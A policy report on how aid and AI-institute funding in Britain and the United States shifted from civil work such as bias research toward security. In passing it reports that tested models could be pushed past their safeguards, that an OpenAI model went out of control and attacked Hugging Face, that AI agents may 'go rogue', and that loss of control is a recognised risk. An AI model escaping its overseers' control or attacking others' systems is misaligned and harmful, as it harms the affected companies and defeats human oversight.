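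Aid had served security before 2001, however. The United States paid for the Marshall Plan partly to keep the Soviet Union from expanding in Europe, and later gave heavily to anti-communist allies such as South Vietnam and Zaire. According to LSE, where the political scientist Jude Howell led a project on aid and counter-terrorism, the change after 2001 extended an existing practice from countries in conflict to development policy in general.

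### How much aid moved after 2001

Moss and colleagues tested the fear that the war on terror would divert aid from the poor. They compared what USAID, then the main American development agency, gave to 145 countries in 1998–2001 and in 2002–05. The table groups their figures, in billions of 1995 dollars.

| Recipients | 1998–2001 | 2002–05 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Afghanistan | under 0.1 | 7.5 | +7.5 |
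| Turkey, Pakistan and Jordan | 0.6 | 3.9 | +3.2 |
| Israel and Egypt | 6.4 | 3.9 | −2.5 |
| The other 138 countries | 12.7 | 12.2 | −0.5 |
| All | 19.8 | 27.5 | +7.7 |

Iraq and Afghanistan, which American forces had invaded, received almost as much as the whole increase. The cuts to Israel and Egypt freed some money for other countries, but American officials had planned them before the attacks. The net fall in the last group roughly equals the decline in aid to Bosnia as its post-war rebuilding ended.

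Moss and colleagues then tested whether five signs that a country mattered to the war on terror, such as a border with Iraq or Afghanistan or troops in the Iraq coalition, predicted a change in its aid per person. After they excluded six unusual recipients, none of the five had a clear effect when tested together, but the Muslim share of the population did when tested alone. That effect implied a shift of about $400 million a year, or a tenth of the aid outside those six countries, though they called the evidence tentative. They also used only country totals, so they would have missed a switch from clinics to police training within Kenya.

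Fleck and Kilby (2010), in *Changing aid regimes?*, followed American aid from 1955 to 2006, with country figures for 119 recipients. Aid to both the poorest countries and other developing countries rose during the war on terror. But the weight given to need, which had grown for 35 years, fell steadily among the core recipients. When the budget grows, a poor country can receive more money even as its poverty counts for less in how officials divide the total.

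*Foreign Aid and Conflicts* (Arezki, Camara and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger change among the 20 largest donors from 1980 to 2021. It compares the aid each donor promised each recipient in years with and without an armed conflict in the recipient country, adjusting for factors such as population and income. On average, a conflict reduced the promised aid by about 54 per cent before 2001 and increased it by about 30 per cent afterwards.

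The direction of this change is more certain than its size. Donors often promise a country nothing in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so Arezki and colleagues replaced each zero with a one before taking logarithms. Their percentages therefore mix changes in the size of grants with decisions to start or stop giving, and they depend partly on the unit of money used. The reversal still appears with other statistical methods, and when the United States is excluded from the donors, and Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya from the recipients.

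That last result seems to conflict with what Moss and colleagues found, which was that only a handful of countries mattered. Timing probably explains part of the difference. When Arezki and colleagues repeated their calculation over successive ten-year periods, the effect of conflict on aid turned positive gradually, so a study that ended in 2005 would have caught only the beginning. The two groups also measured different things. Arezki and colleagues looked at whether a country was in conflict, while Moss and colleagues looked at whether it was important to the war on terror, and the two do not always overlap. Jordan, for example, was important to the war on terror but was not at war.

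The donors' motive is harder to establish than the change in their aid. Arezki and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that donors put their own interests above recipients' needs. But the extra money was mainly grants for health and humanitarian purposes, which a country at war badly needs. Donors before 2001 may have avoided dangerous places where people needed help, and security fears may then have pushed them to go there, which would have matched aid more closely to need.

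A country can receive more aid without that aid reaching everyone in it. Lundgren and Sritharan (2025) point out that large statistical studies often find that aid increases after terrorism, while humanitarian workers warn that official terrorist listings disrupt deliveries to areas that listed groups control. The share of armed conflicts involving a listed group rose from under 5 per cent in the early 1990s to more than half by the early 2020s.

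### Rights records and civil society

In *Human Rights and US Foreign Aid*, Miller (2011) used data from 1977 to 2008 to test whether governments with better human-rights records received more American aid, as they should have, at least until 2001, if officials had followed the 1976 law closely. After the September 11 attacks, governments with poor records were more likely to receive economic aid and received more of it, but the same pattern held under every administration since Reagan's. A better record improved a government's chances only during the Cold War, and only for military aid. Miller attributes this to officials regularly putting poverty, democracy or national security first. In practice, the United States had hardly used human-rights records to choose recipients before the war on terror, so the war cannot have ended that approach.

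For grants to campaigners, lawyers and independent media, the best evidence comes from fieldwork. Howell and Lind (2009) studied Afghanistan, India and Kenya in *Counter-terrorism, aid and civil society*. They expected the effects of counter-terrorism measures to last, because governments had written the measures into law and built bureaucracies to run them.

In Kenya, which suffered terrorist attacks in 1998 and 2002, donors and diplomats pressed the government to co-operate in the war on terror. The government received legal, technical and financial support for new counter-terrorism structures. In *Counter-terrorism and the Politics of Aid*, Lind and Howell (2010) report that these structures raised concerns about human rights and people's freedom to organise, but that civil society's response was muted. Opposition to the proposed anti-terrorism laws came mainly from human-rights campaigners,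 lawyers, Muslim organisations and some politicians. A spending table would not show this pressure, because a donor can keep funding a rights group while also paying for the police unit the group complains about.

Researchers know less about what securitised projects do for the people living near them. Petrikova and Lazell noted this gap in *"Securitized" UK aid projects in Africa* (2021), then evaluated 144 such projects in Kenya, Nigeria and South Sudan. They also argued that Britain had strengthened the trend towards securitised aid in 2020, when it merged its aid department into the Foreign Office.

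### The rule against counting military spending

A donor that pays for another country's weapons cannot report the cost as aid. The current rules are in the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), which donors approved in May 2026 despite the word "draft" in the title. To count as aid, a project's main aim must be the economic development and welfare of developing countries, and donors should not use aid to promote their own security interests.

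Several kinds of work fall partly on each side of the boundary. Some of the examples below come from a shorter OECD guide, *Peace and security expenditures in official development assistance (ODA)*.

| Work in the recipient country | Counts as aid | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Training for ordinary crime prevention | Training to suppress political dissent |
| Armed forces | Human-rights training under civilian oversight | Training that improves fighting capacity |
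| Landmines | Clearing farmland | Clearing land for military exercises |
| Violent extremism | Education, or research on its causes | Armed operations |
| Peacekeeping | Monitoring elections | Enforcement by force |

When a donor's armed forces deliver relief, the donor may count only the additional cost as aid. If its air force flies food to a flooded country, the donor may count the extra fuel but not the crew's normal pay. The fuel counts only if no civilian aircraft could have done the job effectively and in time.

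The rule restrains donors mainly through their reputations. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income as aid, and a government that moves money from funding clinics to funding soldiers reports a lower percentage. This pressure is limited, since only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target in 2025.

The same rule can hide a shift towards security, because aid records exclude military assistance and researchers who rely on them cannot see whether a donor has expanded it. Arezki and colleagues looked separately at American military aid and found that it did not rise systematically in countries at war, but those figures were not directly comparable with their main data.

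Donors also have a reason to describe security work as development. Training for border police might protect local traders and also stop migrants from reaching Europe. The donor first decides which purpose to call primary, though the OECD can question the choice. The OECD's casebook shows how donors have applied the rules, but Development Initiatives' *The revised ODA casebook* objects that the OECD's document does not clearly define the key terms. Development Initiatives, which analyses aid data, wanted definitions so that outsiders could see more of what donors spend on peace and security.

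Changes to the rules on what counts as aid also make the shift harder to measure. At the OECD's *DAC High Level Meeting* in 2016, donors kept the general exclusion of military equipment and services but agreed to update the rules on peace and security. Public Finance Focus reported in *ODA definition revised to include some military and security activities* that campaign groups feared this would divert money from the poorest people. If a revision allows donors to count work they were already doing, recorded security aid rises even though the work hasn't changed.

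### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

After 2001, donors mostly pursued security aims within growing aid budgets. In February 2025, by contrast, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that Britain would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 and spend the savings on defence. The OECD's rule makes such a transfer easier to see, because money moved to defence no longer counts as aid, so Britain's aid total falls.

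The 2025 figures show little of that transfer yet. British aid fell by 10.8 per cent after inflation, which the OECD attributes mainly to lower spending on aid that Britain gives directly, including humanitarian assistance and the cost of supporting refugees inside Britain, part of which counts as aid.

Total aid from the committee's members fell by 23.1 per cent, to $174.3 billion, the largest annual fall on record. The United States caused three-quarters of the fall by cutting its aid by 56.9 per cent. The Trump administration effectively eliminated USAID and terminated about 86 per cent of American aid programmes, according to The Century Foundation's *The Foreign Aid Wipeout*. The grants it ended included those for human rights and for internet freedom, which fund tools to get round censorship, among other things.

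Britain said it would spend its savings on defence, whereas the American administration justified its cuts as part of an "America First" foreign policy. Because American officials were cutting almost everything, including support for HIV patients and refugees, the end of a rights grant in 2025 is weak evidence that they preferred security work to rights work.

Aid is likely to fall further. In April 2026 the OECD projected a drop of 5.8 per cent for that year. OECD (2026) acknowledged in June that aid in 2025 had fallen further than the organisation had expected.

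These totals can't show what happened to groups that study how AI affects human rights. The OECD scheduled the release of its detailed 2025 figures for December 2026, but those figures sort projects by broad purpose. To measure the effect on AI work, a researcher would have to read individual grant descriptions, ask the groups which grants they lost, and check whether another funder replaced the money.

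## How did British funding move from AI safety to AI security?

Britain's AI research body has had four names since 2023, and in 2026 it moved to a different department. Ministers narrowed what it should study in February 2025 but did not announce a large budget increase until October 2026.

### From adoption to safety, 2023–24

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The taskforce's purpose was mainly economic. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials due within six months. Ministers wanted the models to be safe largely so that businesses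 and the public would trust and use them. They did not say how many years the £100 million would cover.

The emphasis changed within five months. On 7 September, ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work on systems that could endanger public safety and global security, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In addition to the institute's broad programme of tests, DSIT suggested research on finding bias in training data and on preventing personalised assistants from keeping people in "filter bubbles" of opinions they already agree with.

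In May 2024, nine months before the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, ministers expanded its civil work with £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", the study of how institutions and infrastructure can adapt to AI. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, an eligible project might try to stop fake images from spreading on social platforms rather than change the models that generate them.

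### Kyle's letter of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee.

Kyle gave AISI two new tasks. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study crime and security problems. AISI would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or available for anyone to download. In the *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of how suddenly a capable model could appear.

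The word "security" had changed meaning. In AISI's founding document, it had meant protecting AI systems themselves. Kyle used it to mean protecting the public from people who use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or abuse children. Fraud and child abuse seldom threaten the state, so even the narrower mandate went beyond national security.

Kyle wrote that AISI would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The plan for AISI's first tests had included bias and disinformation, but not freedom of speech. The words "such as" left it unclear what would happen to the plan's other civil subjects.

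In the UK government's announcement of the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle denied that the work itself was changing. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He could be right about the work only if AISI had done little on bias despite its mandate, and he did not say how much it had done. The letter is therefore better evidence that the mandate changed than that the research did.

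AISI could continue to study dangers that involve no criminal or foreign enemy, a large part of its old mandate, because Kyle also treated loss of control over AI as a risk. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which warned that the models themselves could become a source of risk if people stopped directing them. Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

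### Where the work on bias went

Kyle told Onwurah that DSIT was dealing with bias and free speech through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was small, and it was almost over when Kyle wrote his letter in February 2025. The UK government opened it in 2023 with up to £400,000 for up to three projects, and called this the first round of submissions. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme eventually gave more than £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025. DSIT published the findings that December without announcing another round. AISI's budget for 2025–26 was about 140 times the Challenge's total funding.

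The four teams learned a lot for the money. Coefficient Systems, a software company, and a partner asked nine language models to rank nearly identical CVs that differed in the candidate's name, so any consistent preference had to come from the name. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. Researchers at King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. It did worse for people with short medical records, such as younger patients and emergency admissions, and the team redesigned it to reduce the gap.

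The other two grants went to the Open University, for software that predicts which students need help, and to the Alan Turing Institute, for a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. DSIT concluded that all four teams had found some bias, although the Turing team found no significant gap between the two groups of countries it compared.

These projects studied particular uses of AI in hospitals, universities, recruitment and finance. AISI gets early access to the most advanced models, so it could have looked for similar faults in them before the public started using them, and Kyle named nobody else who would do this.

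AI assurance, his other example, means checking that an AI system works as its supplier promises and complies with the law. It covers security and reliability as well as fairness, so an assurance budget would not show how much officials were spending on bias.

### The government's case and the objections

In Munich, Kyle argued that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. He also cited their findings that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks that bypass its safeguards. Like ministers in 2023, he made the economic argument that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. In his letter he wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no survey.

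The test results were a good reason to spend more on preventing misuse, but they were irrelevant to how much harm bias does. Kyle's point about scientists is stronger, because anyone who measures bias must first choose a definition of fairness, and DSIT's own grant-holders found that choice difficult. But AISI could have reported its measurements under several definitions and let ministers choose among them.

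A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* praised the fast action on criminal misuse but objected that the government was abandoning harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. The founding document supports that objection, at least on bias.

AI Now, an American research institute often critical of the AI industry, objected on national-security grounds and did not mention bias. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, took AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, as a sign that ministers were turning to using advanced AI in defence. Khlaaf argued that advanced AI models themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data.

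Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that the systems would be declared safe after superficial checks, before they were ready. Khlaaf thought evaluations should be independent, separate from industry partnerships, and held to the standards of safety-critical engineering.

Khlaaf read more into the defence partnership than ministers had announced. They had said the laboratory would help AISI judge what dangerous science a model could assist with, but had not asked it to decide whether soldiers could rely on a model. There is stronger evidence for the worry about industry. Kyle told Parliament that AISI's testing was rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies, and the government announced an agreement with one of them, Anthropic, on using AI in public services in the same press release as the new name.

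### A flat budget

The new mandate did not at first bring AISI more money. In her June 2025 spending review, Chancellor Rachel Reeves gave it £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The law firm Osborne Clarke counted the institute among the beneficiaries in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025).

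DSIT (2025) published yearly figures that October of £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The £240 million therefore covered four years, with annual funding 9 per cent below the 2025–26 level even before inflation. DSIT said the money would maintain AISI's current operations, and warned that all its figures were only a guide.

In the same plans, DSIT intended to spend slightly less on the institute, which now had "security" in its name, and more on civil science. It planned to raise the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of university research, from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion over the period, though a small part of that rise came from a change in what the figure included.

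The founding document gave no figure for the taskforce's 2024–25 funding, so it is unclear whether £60 million a year meets the 2023 promise to continue that funding.

### AISI's grants to outside researchers

AISI supports outside researchers through three programmes.

| Programme | Launched | Total | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million earmarked | 20 projects |
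| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 each |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million, including partners' money | Over 60 projects, £50,000 to £1 million each |

Labour ministers kept the systemic safety scheme they had inherited. When they announced its details, they still included deepfakes and misinformation alongside cyberattacks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

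The Challenge Fund opened three weeks after the renaming. Ministers presented it as a contribution to national security that would also encourage businesses to adopt AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It pays for research on misuse, on protecting critical systems from failure and on keeping people in control of autonomous AI. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world may apply. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* explains that shortlisted applicants refine their proposals with an AISI researcher before the final decision. AISI can therefore influence the research questions as well as choose which proposals to fund.

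The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds alignment research, the study of how to build AI that follows people's intentions and stays under their control. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60. One winning team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying which rules and incentives would keep advanced AI systems safe without making them useless. AISI's largest grant programme therefore deals with the danger from the models themselves, which Kyle kept in the mandate, and hardly at all with criminals or hostile states.

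Much of the £27 million came from outside AISI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI's announcement does not separate its own contribution from theirs, so the total does not measure British public spending.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

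### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, took over AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as reported in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

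Officials justified the move on grounds of economic growth and better public services, not security. On the same day, they transferred the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign takeovers for national-security risks, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The move returned AISI in one respect to an earlier arrangement, since the 2023 taskforce had reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

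However, the move reversed a plan. In June 2025 Osborne Clarke had described AISI as on its way to becoming an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Instead, it ended up closer to ministers, which could affect the independence of its evaluations. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, raised a more immediate concern, telling ministers that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, long enough for developers to produce three generations of the most advanced models.

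The closure of DSIT also left it unclear who would take over the work on bias. Officials moved online safety and misinformation to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but their fact sheet on the changes did not list who would be responsible for AI assurance or fairness research.

### The October 2026 Budget

The large increase came in the Budget of 28 October 2026. Chancellor John Healey had announced most of the AI measures four days earlier, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The table combines the Treasury's figures with those in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association. Where the table gives two figures, the sources differ.

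| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (100); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
| AISI | 120 | Testing AI models and developing technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weak points in the country's computer systems with AI |
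| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber defence by AI agents |
| Research and development procurement | 60 or 80 | Contracts for new products in health, care, AI security and assurance |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | 60 | AI projects across government |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | AI adoption and skills in the regions |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Research on jobs, productivity and living standards |
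| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 to 20 | Training chip designers |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | AI for everyday problems, starting with health |

techUK's chief executive put this package at more than £600 million before the Budget, and techUK put it at more than £700 million afterwards. The Pathfinder Fund and the higher figure for procurement account for the difference. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. It also mentions £154 million for cyber defences, which may include the vulnerability centre and the cyber shield.

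The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industries. This money may overlap with the AI Economics Institute's £23 million over three years, which is for the same subject. The Treasury did not say what period any other sum in its announcement covers.

The size of AISI's yearly increase depends on the missing dates. If the £120 million is spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it adds £40 million a year to the planned £60 million, an increase of two-thirds. If it has to last into the 2030s, the yearly increase is much smaller.

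Most of the new security money is not for AI safety research. The biosecurity laboratory, the vulnerability centre and the cyber shield will use AI against dangers such as disease and hacking, whereas AISI studies the dangers of AI itself. The biosecurity money also has a clear civil use, since a system that spots an engineered virus early should also help to spot a natural one. American biodefence money after 2001 also served both security and civil purposes.

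OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which let its scientists use the companies' models without paying. That is as much as twice the government's £100 million, but the companies may give less than the maximum, and the credits may cost them much less than the listed price. None of the credits go to AISI, which tests both companies' models.

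Recent events had made the spending easier to justify. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. On 22 October, two days before Healey's announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that the disruption took 32 British government services offline for a time. The disruption is very unlikely to have caused the increase, because the Treasury would have needed more than two days to put together a package of this size, and techUK had already asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Budget.

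Nothing in the package is specifically for work on bias. Companies can bid for assurance contracts under the procurement scheme, but techUK noted that the government's plan for independent assurance of AI systems had no dedicated funding.

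## How has US funding been divided between civil and security work?

American officials, like British ones, changed the purpose of their AI institute without at first giving it much more money. Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years, CAISI went from a new institute with mostly civil tasks to one that mainly tests AI models for threats to national security. The government renamed it again in autumn 2026, as CAISSI, but documents on its funding mostly use the earlier name.

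### CAISI's $10 million

Congress funds CAISI through NIST's budget. The instructions that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, including up to $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. Congress therefore left at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in NIST and did not guarantee CAISI any funding.

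In 2026, most of NIST's AI money was still for work outside the institute with the security mandate. This wider work has produced the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies and public bodies use to find and reduce risks in their own systems. The funding total doesn't separate safety research from general measurement science within that work.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brought its funding for the year to about $15 million. Britain's AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

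The Technology Modernization Fund exists to help civilian agencies replace outdated technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* explains that since May 2025 the fund's managers have given priority to projects whose agencies will repay the full amount, though they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation work. If CAISI has to repay the full loan, its repayments will eventually equal a year's appropriation at the current level.

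### The turn to security under Biden

The institute began turning to security work a year after its launch. On 20 November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST said the taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

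The taskforce came two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, but it carried out a National Security Memorandum on AI that President Biden had signed in October, before the election. Biden's officials justified the taskforce by saying that the United States had to keep its lead in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The Trump administration later made the same two arguments for CAISI.

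The taskforce's first members included the National Security Agency, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Each agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources for joint risk assessments and for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. CAISI's staff can question a model about nuclear materials, for example, but may need a weapons scientist from a national laboratory to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

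CAISI's appropriation doesn't include that scientist's salary, so the government spends more on security testing than CAISI's budget shows. Nobody has published the difference. Civil testing is less likely to receive similar uncounted support, since most of the taskforce's members joined for their knowledge of weapons, cyberattacks or infrastructure.

Biden's officials added national-security testing to the institute's civil tasks without announcing that they were dropping any. The larger break with the civil mandate came in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, removing "safety" from the name. CAISI's instructions then came mainly from Lutnick and from America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for American dominance in AI that the White House published in July 2025. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems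 and for joint research on them.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under the heading of "national security testing". It had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release and allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information.

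Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A normal model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it mainly measures how well the refusals work. With the safeguards gone, evaluators can find out what the model could do for an attacker who bypassed them. Both results matter for safety, but the second is more useful to an agency that wants to know how dangerous the underlying technology is.

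CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how many concerned national security or how many took place in classified settings. The agreements therefore show what CAISI may do with a developer's model, but are weaker evidence of how its staff divide their time.

### What the administration wants to buy

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $73 million for AI in NIST's programme on emerging technologies, up from $56 million. CAISI's budget would rise from about $11 million to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's new total at $28 million, apparently because they attributed the programme's whole $17 million increase to CAISI.

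By the committee's figures, NIST's other AI work would get about $46 million, almost the same as before. CAISI's share of the programme's AI money would grow from a fifth to well over a third. The administration wanted both this growth and a 14 per cent cut to the overall budget for NIST's laboratories, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating the capabilities and vulnerabilities of American and foreign systems and the national-security threats they pose. Gates and Szakal mentioned cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and the most advanced Chinese models. Tests of Chinese models can serve several purposes, such as helping a hospital check whether a cheap model it wants to use leaks patient data, or helping an intelligence agency judge how far behind the Chinese developer is.

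Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Free expression is a rights-based aim, so the administration had not excluded rights altogether. Britain had made almost the opposite choice when Peter Kyle told AISI not to focus on freedom of speech. Although the request included money for publishing evaluations, the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments in June, two months after sending the request to Congress.

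The administration also gave economic reasons. It wanted CAISI to speed up innovation and help American companies beat foreign competitors. Supporters of NIST's civil work have adopted similar language. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including AI safety groups, consumer advocates and software companies, asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI. They began with America's technological edge, though they also wrote about public trust and protection from harm.

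### Bills to put CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so a commerce secretary can change them at will. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to give CAISI a legal basis through H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

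Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the work CAISI would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's Republican chairman said he supported a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have voted for the amendment. Part of the obstacle was a House rule that, Transformer reported, prevents a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the appropriators. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million.

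At the July hearing, Obernolte cited a new reason to spend more. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. The case for a larger CAISI thus included loss of control as well as the danger from foreign enemies.

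A more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act, exists only as a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license private auditors to examine the leading developers' models. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed that provision, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in the Congress that ends in January 2027.

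H.R. 9363 would require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some committee members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department. A move to Energy or Defense could turn CAISI further towards security even if its budget and mandate stayed the same, because its staff would answer to officials responsible for weapons. But one argument for a move is about safety, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job of promoting economic growth can conflict with finding fault in American products.

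The Senate bill S. 3952 covers CAISI under a heading on voluntary standards, evaluation tools and testbeds, and keeps CAISI's existing name. The House committee also approved several smaller bills on the same day as Obernolte's. They would have NIST support research on the origin of digital content, one of the institute's original tasks, and set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. Lawmakers were therefore still giving NIST civil work on AI safety while they put "security" into CAISI's name.

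All these bills would only authorise spending, and the amount authorised can be much larger than the amount the administration requests. For fiscal 2027, Congress authorised $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, while the administration requested $4 billion.

### The unfinished budget for 2027

By early December 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for the fiscal year that began in October. The table shows the main proposals, in millions of dollars. The NIST totals include building work and local projects chosen by members of Congress, so they vary for reasons unrelated to AI.

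| | CAISI | NIST | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | up to 10 | 1,847 | 8,750 |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | 27 | 854 | 3,963 |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | up to 15 | 1,300 | 7,000 |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate draft | not in the summary | 1,100 | 8,800 |

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) would require NIST to use part of the $15 million for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify their location. Location checks could help officials find chips smuggled to China in breach of export controls. The grants would serve a clear national-security aim, but they would leave less of the extra $5 million for testing models.

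In the same report, the committee gave NIST an instruction headed "Open Source AI Safety". It concerns AI models that anyone can download and lists threats to the AI system itself: tampering, malicious changes, compromised suppliers and leaked data. It doesn't mention unfair or unreliable answers. Someone searching budget documents would count this work as safety research or as security, depending on which word they searched for.

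The Senate's Republican majority published its draft on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The sums for NIST and NSF come from the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which presents both agencies' work as a way to keep the country at the forefront of fields such as AI.

Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills by 1 October. A temporary law signed in September funds the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Under such a law, CAISI would have to operate on about $10 million a year and whatever remains of its loan.

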